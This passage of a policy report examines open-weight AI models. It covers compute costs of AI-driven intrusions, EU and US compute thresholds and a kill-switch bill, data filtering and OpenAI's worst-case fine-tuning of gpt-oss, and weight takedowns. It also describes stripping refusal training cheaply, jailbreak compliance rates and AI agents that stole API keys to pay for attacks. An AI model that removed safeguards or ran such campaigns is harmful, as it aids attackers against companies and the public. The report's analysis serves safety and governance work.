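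In the intrusion example, a hundredfold increase turns 100 million tokens into 10 billion and 22 hours of one H100 into 93 days. That would hinder a criminal who wants to attack many companies at once. Some evidence also suggests that cost already deters attackers. In August 2026, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3, which was more powerful than DeepSeek's models. TeamT5 believed that K3 was too expensive for hackers to run. But K3's weights had been public for a few weeks at most, so the absence of incidents may also reflect how new it was.

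Ord points out the main exception. Someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can use a great deal of inference on each, so more models become good enough for that person's purpose. His example is information that helps someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. Cyber intrusion may be a better example, because Ord says extra inference helps most where a solution can be objectively verified, as in mathematics and programming. An agent can test an attack by trying it, but checking a laboratory procedure proposed by a model takes longer.

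The argument is weaker still if the attacker can wait. The 93 days of chip time could be one chip running for three months or 93 chips running for a day. The slow option attracts no attention and fails only when the attacker has a deadline, for instance because the target is about to fix a flaw. An attacker would need about a hundred H100s to get through the 1.4 billion tokens of the Vapor Panda intrusion in three hours.

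Inference is also getting cheaper. At the yearly rate that *The Price of Progress* measured, today's budget would buy a hundred times as much inference in two to three years. This might take longer for people who host their own models, because hardware needs probably fall more slowly than prices.

Extra inference also has limits, and a small model left running for a year doesn't become a frontier model. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), and notes that the gains often flatten after inference has been multiplied a few more times. AISI's tests found no such plateau up to 100 million tokens, but they don't show what happens at 10 billion.

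Ord may be right in some cases that open weights will matter less, but he also expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective at controlling who has access to AI. He reasons that developers need to concentrate chips in one place for training but can spread inference across many sites and suppliers. Heavier inference makes large-scale misuse more expensive, but regulators would have to watch hardware in more places.

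### Purchases, bills, electricity and traffic

Purchases reveal little except large installations. An order for thousands of data-centre chips involves a manufacturer, a distributor and usually a lender, any of whom can ask what the chips are for. Two dozen chips fit into three ordinary AI servers, which universities and small companies buy for their own research. A seller learns nothing from the sale of a single gaming card, and a patient buyer can collect several from different shops or second-hand.

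Cloud bills are more informative, because the provider knows the customer and sees the hours accumulate. But an H100 rents for a few dollars an hour, so the 22-hour intrusion costs less than $100 and looks like a student's project on an invoice. The bill may also go to someone else. Amazon discovered attackers who had spent about a month stealing the access keys that companies use to pay for language models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the attackers' agents tested each key and added it to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the search for more keys. The victims might notice an unexpected charge, but a pool spreads the cost over many accounts. Theft on this scale also undercuts Ord's premise that whoever has the weights must still pay for the inference.

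An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the intrusion uses about 15 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car needs for 80 kilometres. Two dozen H100s draw 17 kilowatts before cooling, which would stand out in a flat but not in a workshop. Only the operator of the 9,300 chips, which draw 6.5 megawatts before cooling, would have to negotiate with a power company. For smaller users, a meter reading can't show whether the electricity ran a model, a heater or a car charger, and the law may limit who can see the reading.

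Network traffic reveals even less about self-hosted inference. When the model runs on a user's own machine, the questions and answers never leave it. If the user rents a remote server, 100 million tokens of text is only about 400 megabytes, less data than an hour of streamed video. Downloading the weights is more visible, since K3's take up 1.56 TB, but gpt-oss-120b's are about the size of a large video game, and the user downloads them only once.

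The attack itself produces traffic, and the FBI warns that ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alarms, although it can act faster than defenders can organise a response. Investigators have also found the attackers' control panels. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys counted 1,465 machines with an ARTEX panel open to the internet. About 650 sat in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that looked like separate installations. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the scan would miss panels behind a firewall.

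Amazon caught the key thieves with decoy machines that imitated popular services for reaching language models. The thieves' agents sent the decoys requests that contained the agents' own notes on the campaign. Check Point got its information from databases that careless operators had left open. An attacker with a private model and a locked control panel would have avoided both mistakes while using just as much compute.

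## Do training-compute thresholds affect people who run models?

Hardware use reveals only the largest operations, so lawmakers have mostly regulated the earlier stage of training. A developer whose model crosses a training-compute threshold takes on duties such as testing it for dangerous abilities. Crossing the threshold doesn't make the model illegal or limit what people may do with it.

A threshold suits training because developers must reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much computation a run will take. Nobody can predict how much inference the public will do with the finished model, or for what purpose. Processing a trillion tokens a day with gpt-oss-120b would use 10^25 FLOP in under three years. Using more than that to train a model would subject its developer to the European Union's strictest duties for AI models, but no threshold applies to users who run that much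 inference.

### The European threshold

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. The European Commission enforces these duties, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

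Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the current text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

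According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

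The 10^25 figure is cumulative, so developers must add up the computation used for the first large training run, later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the production of any private synthetic training data. A developer's own inference can therefore count if its output goes into training, but a customer's inference never does. Developers may leave out the computation that trained a "parent" model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. This matters for self-hosting because distillation is a common way to make a capable model small enough for a home computer.

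Small models tend to stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of training data. A model that uses all of its 40 billion weights, about the largest that fits on the best gaming card, would reach the threshold after 42 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits on the same card but uses only about 3 billion weights per token, would need more than 500 trillion. Kimi K3, which needs sixteen data-centre chips to run, would reach the threshold after 16 trillion. Training gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a laptop, took about a fifth of that much compute.

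### What the Act asks of open-weight developers

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Such a provider also doesn't have to appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. These exemptions don't apply if the model has systemic risk.

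Many open-weight models don't qualify. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement once a product reaches a certain number of users. It does accept proportionate terms against dangerous uses and lets a developer verify the identity of people who download the model.

But a developer that loses the exemption mostly has to write more documents. None of the four duties requires it to find out who downloads the model or what they do with it.

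Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including while people are using it, which is hard when the developer can't see that use. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition of a recall for AI systems, which covers getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that hosts a model can comply in minutes, but one that has published the weights can't disable the copies people already have.

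### A hobbyist, a firm and a fine-tuner

Consider three people in the EU who download the same open-weight model.

The first is a hobbyist who runs it at home. The Act calls someone who uses an AI system a "deployer", but the definition leaves out personal, non-professional use, and Article 2 separately excludes the obligations of individuals who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". She therefore has no duties as a deployer, and she has none as a provider because she hasn't placed a model on the market. This would be true even if the model had taken a hundred times the threshold to train. The exclusion wouldn't cover a freelance translator who runs the same model for paying clients, because that use is professional. It also removes duties only under this Act, so other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply to home use.

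The second person manages a firm that runs the model for its staff. The firm is a deployer, and its duties depend on what it uses the model for. Ranking job applicants counts as a high-risk use and brings many more obligations than drafting emails, whichever model the firm uses. Article 2 also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. This exemption helps people who publish such systems, but it doesn't obviously cover a private tool that a firm has built around an open model.

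The threshold could apply directly to this firm in one unusual case. Suppose a developer offers its model only outside the EU and clearly forbids its use on the European market. If the firm builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU anyway, the European Commission considers the firm the model's provider. Even though the firm trained nothing, it would then take on the developer's duties, including those for systemic risk if the model is above the threshold.

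The third person fine-tunes the model and publishes the result. The Commission regards him as the provider of a new model only if his changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If he doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

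The table converts the test into chip time, assuming an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed. It includes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. Training it took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*.

| Original model | Compute above which a modifier becomes a provider | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 700,000 hours |
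| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 million hours |
| A model exactly at the 10^25 threshold | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.1 million hours |
| No systemic risk, training compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 31,000 hours |

At two dollars per GPU-hour, someone modifying gpt-oss-120b would have to spend about $1.4 million before becoming a provider. Researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. The threshold is therefore several thousand times too high to cover the cheapest and most worrying modification. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and that it is meant mainly for the future.

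Under the last row, someone who modifies a model can become a provider after spending roughly $60,000 to $90,000 if the original developer keeps its training compute secret and outsiders can't estimate it. A small company might spend that much, so the developer's secrecy would leave its customers in a worse legal position.

A modifier who meets the test has fewer duties than the original developer, because he has to document only his own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, he takes on the full systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. If he publishes his version purely as a hobby, he may fall outside the rules however much compute he used, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

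The Commission's general test is whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk. Removing a powerful model's refusals could change that risk a great deal with very little compute, so the Commission could in principle call the person who did it a provider. But its *General FAQ* describes the one-third figure as the specific condition and reassures developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers. Anyone who relied on that would have a good argument against a surprise enforcement action.

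### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter. The order required reports to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

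California's legislature then tried a broader approach with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill set an absolute threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations. A covered model fine-tuned with more than that would have counted as a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original. The threshold is more than ten times the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b from scratch, so the provision would not have affected hobbyists.

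California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and imposes duties on developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model of that size. New York's RAISE Act likewise regulates those who train frontier models. Running a downloaded model isn't training it, so neither law imposes duties on private users who only run one. Illinois also has a frontier law, which would cover these users only if its definition of a developer included people who merely run a model.

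### How capability can grow below a threshold

Thresholds can influence self-hosted use only through the models they cover, so their effect depends partly on which capable models they miss. AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. In Ansari's summary of her view, more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk, and part of a model's capability comes from how people use it.

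Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to obtain a highly capable model without crossing a threshold, which Ansari also summarises:

- fine-tune a smaller model that already exists;
- reuse components of existing models;
- expand a trained model instead of training a large one from the start;
- let the finished model do more inference than would normally be economical.

The EU's counting rules cover much of the first three. A provider must count the computation it uses for fine-tuning, as well as the computation used to train any existing weights it merges or starts from. Fine-tuning by somebody else mostly falls outside the rules because of the one-third test. So does distillation, because the parent model's training doesn't count. A user's extra inference falls entirely outside the rules because it happens after the developer has published the model.

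DeepSeek-R1 used about a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in training and, as Caparelli Piochi points out, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model. This is good evidence that in early 2025 a model near the frontier could stay well below the threshold. We can't tell from this comparison how much of R1's performance came from its long reasoning, because better training methods also helped and OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute.

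Ansari suggests that extra inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it looks optimistic. Ord cites an estimate that making up for a hundredfold cut in training compute would take between 100 and 16,000 times as much inference, and the gains often flatten out well before that.

Inference still creates a problem for the safety tests that a threshold triggers. If the developer tests a model with short reasoning, and a user at home lets it reason for a week, the test may understate what the user can get from it. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget they will offer, and declare that budget. This works for a hosted model because the operator can enforce the limit. For open weights, the proposal is only to state the budget in the model's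 documentation, and a user willing to wait can exceed it. Testing at several budgets would be more useful for open weights, because the results would show whether the dangerous capability was still improving when the test stopped.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^23 in three years. The compute used to train leading models also grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold comes to cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

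The AI Act allows for this by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But the Act's standard is relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says it has no fixed level of capability in mind. A relative standard suits cyberattacks better than harms that need only a fixed level of skill, such as advice on a weapon. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card trail the best ones by months, so by the time such a capability reaches home computers, the model that provides it may no longer be advanced enough to count.

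### The case for a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and don't claim that training compute measures risk. They want a threshold that picks out models for closer examination and can be updated. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares small companies, universities and individuals.

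That last advantage matters a lot for open models. People publish large numbers of modified versions, often for free. If every version had to pass a dangerous-capability test first, the burden would fall mainly on hobbyists and researchers, while anyone with bad intentions could skip the test and share the file privately. Ansari criticizes thresholds as a complete system but agrees that they are useful for preliminary screening.

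The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens to the models the filter misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate them as posing systemic risk. That is a reasonable backstop for a hosted model, whose operator can still add safeguards or withdraw it once officials notice the problem, but a poor one for open weights, because by then anyone may have a copy. Missing a dangerous model therefore does much more harm when the developer publishes the weights, which is an argument for examining open-weight models at a lower level of compute than closed ones. The AI Act's presumption applies at 10^25 FLOP to both.

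Developers' duty to assess models above the threshold before release can help even though it doesn't apply to users. The period before release is the last time one company can change the model for everybody. A developer that finds a serious problem can retrain the model, delay it or keep the weights private, and each choice affects both hobbyists and criminals.

The assessments may also help with models below the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues argue that responsible development at the frontier can give others time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. Defenders can use that time only if the developer or the regulator shares what the tests found.

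How much of this happens in practice is unclear. The Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, and models already on the European market before August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Act covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU, but a company with little business there would lose little by not complying, and Europeans could still download its weights from a site abroad. Even a developer that complies fully has a good deal of discretion, because the Act requires it to assess and reduce the risks of a powerful model but doesn't set a level of risk above which it must withhold the weights.

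## How much can a developer control by deciding what to release?

The AI Act mostly lets developers decide whether to publish a powerful model's weights. This is the last decision a developer can make for every copy, because afterwards it can change only the copies it runs itself. Toh and Jain add that publication makes the developer's safety tests less useful. The tests cover the published file, but other people fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with other models and upload the results. Nothing ensures that anyone tests those versions before people use them.

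### The choices before release

A developer has several options between keeping a model private and publishing everything.

| Choice | What it prevents | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights private | Self-hosted use and modification | Theft of the weights, or an equal open model from a rival |
| Publish after a delay | Self-hosted use during the delay | A leak or a rival's release before the delay ends |
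| Publish a smaller or weakened model | Self-hosted use of the strongest abilities | Further training, or a stronger open model from a rival |
| Give access to vetted users first | Use by strangers | If the users receive the weights, one person who shares them |
| Publish under a restrictive licence | Open breaches by companies that fear a lawsuit | Anyone who ignores the licence |

A developer keeps the most control by keeping the weights private, but rivals can still copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling one of Anthropic's closed models to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). If the accusation is right, some of the closed model's abilities reached an open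 model even though Anthropic kept the weights private.

A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. The best open models trail closed ones by a matter of months, so a company that publishes its flagship a year late probably adds little to what attackers can already download. The Manhattan Institute proposes making delayed releases routine in the United States. AI companies would receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The institute admits that few models would qualify, because they would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

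Staged access works best when early users never receive the model file. Anthropic offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive security work, and it can end that access. Toh and Jain propose a system based on this principle, in which regulators rather than developers would assign each model to a tier. Anyone could download limited models meant for teaching. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and nobody outside the developer could download the most capable. The system would still need every important developer to take part, including those abroad.

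Licences are weaker because they depend on the user's willingness to comply, and users can easily avoid them by choosing another model. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases carry the very permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. A government that imposed stricter terms by law might also face free-speech objections.

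### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

People can remove refusal training from open-weight models. Some researchers have therefore tried to train models that never learn dangerous material, so that removing the refusals reveals nothing useful.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model's training text was unfiltered. For others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed some of them to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

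The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning didn't fall.

To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the team trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best of those safeguards. They also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the other safeguards.

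The attack was still small in absolute terms, taking 17 hours on two H200 chips, which cost roughly $100 to rent for that long. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can do this could easily continue for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, because the research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. The need for such text would probably stop a novice. A state weapons programme already employs people who could write it, though such a programme also has less need of the model.

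A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When the researchers put a relevant passage in front of the question, the filtered models answered well, and a self-hosted model with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers note that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking, another technique, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful subjects, did block this use of supplied text. But none of the defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

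Later work, mostly on small models, supports intervening early. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a useful document can contain a few unwanted passages. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in the larger models. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is over a thousand times larger than any model Rathi and Radford tested.

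In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. At intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at medicine, their stand-in for an unwanted subject. To bring a model with one billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If this works in large models, it would make the attack considerably harder. The developer would have to balance stronger suppression against the model's performance on the text it is supposed to learn.

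Filtering training data seems to suit biology better than hacking. Detailed knowledge of pathogens comes from a fairly small set of documents, while a model that writes good software already knows much of what it needs to attack software. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question because offensive and defensive cyber skills are so closely intertwined. It also raises the question of whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text that passes a filter.

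### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also attack its own model before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff and over a million dollars' worth of computing, who could modify the model extensively but couldn't train an equal one from scratch.

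The team first trained the model until it almost never refused unsafe requests. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with a web browser, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges. The team compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

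On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's best open model of the time. The version modified for hacking also scored below o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints.

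Before OpenAI published the weights, its safety advisory group judged that even this modified model did not reach High risk in biology or cybersecurity, and the company found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests.

This is a much better test than counting how often the published version refuses, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. The team didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added, but this flaw works in OpenAI's favour. A more serious problem is that the test measures what an attacker could do in August 2025, while the weights remain available indefinitely. Many of the failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and attackers can now connect the same weights to better software for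 directing agents.

The experiment also shows that filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as the company's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without this reduction.

### Chinese developers hold back

In autumn 2026 several Chinese companies became more cautious about releases. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI took a different approach in August, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

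These decisions followed a proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The companies may also have had their own reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities would reach a threshold where "it's actually possible to do harm", and that biological abilities would soon follow.

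Alibaba's decision is the easiest to assess, because users can't restore abilities in a model whose weights they don't have. For Hy4 and K3.1 Pro, much depends on how the developers reduced the models' hacking abilities. If they only trained the models to refuse hacking requests, an attacker could easily reverse the change. If they removed hacking material from the training data, an attacker would have to teach the model those skills, which *Deep Ignorance* suggests is harder. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "it's not perfect".

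Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of whether the reductions survive fine-tuning. A convincing test would resemble OpenAI's. Testers would train the published model on hacking tasks, with a realistic budget, and compare it with a version that the developer had never weakened. A low score without that training would be much weaker evidence. The companies also claim to have reduced offensive ability while improving defensive ability, which gives some reason for doubt because both involve finding flaws in software.

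Even if the reductions hold, they apply only to new models. The weights of Kimi K3 have been public since July, so attackers can keep using it instead of its successor, K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's models have been especially popular with hackers, and Ding and Anderson don't name DeepSeek among the companies that have held back. The benefit should grow over time as the older models fall behind and defenders fix the flaws that attackers can find with them.

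### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best American models and started a public argument in the United States, where some officials were considering sanctions against Chinese developers. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and more than 70 eventually signed. OpenAI and Google joined within days, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as Anthropic's ally on the issue that same week. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline to sign.

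The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it says defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. It also warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

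Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse them. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

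Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios notes that critics, including Trump adviser David Sacks, fear rules that would mainly protect the largest companies from competition. These commercial interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are right.

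The facts favor the letter on cybersecurity and Amodei on biology. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's investigators needed an open model because closed ones refused to help. Defenders can also repair software within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can update people's immune systems that quickly.

The practical disagreement is about when to act. If policymakers wait for evidence that an open-weight model has caused harm, the model will already have spread, so testing before release makes more sense. But Amodei's statement does not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or what should happen if it does. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and would therefore need China's cooperation.

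### Does one developer's restraint matter?

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little danger beyond that of models people can already download. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another does little to limit an attacker. OpenAI made an argument of this kind in its second conclusion about gpt-oss.

The argument is correct but incomplete, and the effect of withholding a model can be expressed as a delay. Suppose the leading open-weight developer withholds a model. If a rival publishes an equal one three months later, defenders have gained three months, but if the rival publishes the following week, they have gained only a week. A developer with many equals can therefore cause little delay alone, while one that is clearly ahead can cause more. Several developers who hold back together can cause a longer delay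 still, which makes the Chinese companies' near-simultaneous decisions more important than any one of them would have been.

However, small steps can add up. If ten developers each publish a model 3% more capable than the last, each can truthfully call its contribution marginal, but the tenth model is 34% more capable than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. When developers assess marginal risk, a rival model counts as an equal only if it can do the same dangerous things after similar fine-tuning, and similar scores on public tests don't establish that.

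By the same reasoning, a model that adds little danger because people already have something just as good may also add little benefit. Supporters of publishing can answer that models differ in more than capability. The Manhattan Institute wants American open models partly because American tests found DeepSeek's much easier to manipulate. In those tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks to get around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. That is a good reason for a hospital to prefer an American model, though it makes little difference to an attacker who can remove the refusals from either.

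### Shutting down a model that nobody can recall

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

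The bill applies to a company only if it operates the model, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. At two dollars an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours on an H100, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the European threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b would have cost only about $4 million at that price.

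A developer that publishes weights and offers no hosted service would therefore have no duties under the bill. Someone who runs a downloaded copy at home would have none either, because she doesn't offer it to others and the bill separately exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A cloud company that hosts another developer's open model could be covered if it earned enough from that model. An emergency order would then stop the hosted endpoint but not the private copies.

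The difficult case is a large company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. The bill would require the company to be able to "shut down such technology", but doesn't specify whether this includes copies on other people's machines. If it does, the company can't comply, so covered companies would in effect have to stop publishing their largest models. If the requirement covers only the company's own service, the company can comply without affecting anyone who has downloaded the weights. The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the bill, which refers to accounts, user access and the allocation of computing power. But the department would have to update the bill's main definitions every year, taking into account how companies make their weights available. A later rule could therefore extend the duties to publishers.

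The bill's supporters have mainly had closed models in mind. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) published his argument that Congress should act quickly because "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies' systems. But the bill might not cover some of these break-ins. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a structured test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes both such tests and models that a company doesn't offer to others. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year.

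### Removing files from hosting sites

Most people get open weights from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. These sites can make a model harder to get by deleting the files, hiding them from search results or limiting downloads to approved accounts. This could deter casual users, who may not know where else to look. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it and upload it elsewhere.

Modified versions make removal harder. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file it has banned, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the file. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen alone, so deleting an original could leave many modified versions in place. CBS News found that Hugging Face also lists thousands of models under a common term for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Deleting those would inconvenience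 people who can't make their own, but others could make more as long as the originals remained available.

Removal probably works best for very large models. The compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B fits on a cheap memory stick, but sending Kimi K3 to a thousand people would require transmitting about 1,560 TB. Few volunteers would pay for that, although they could share the work by passing pieces of the file among themselves. The site would also have to remove the model quickly, because a user with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download all of K3 in about three and a half hours.

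## Can export controls on model weights work?

Deleting a model from a download site doesn't remove the copies people already have, so some governments have considered stopping weights from leaving the country. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips.

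### When does a model cross a border?

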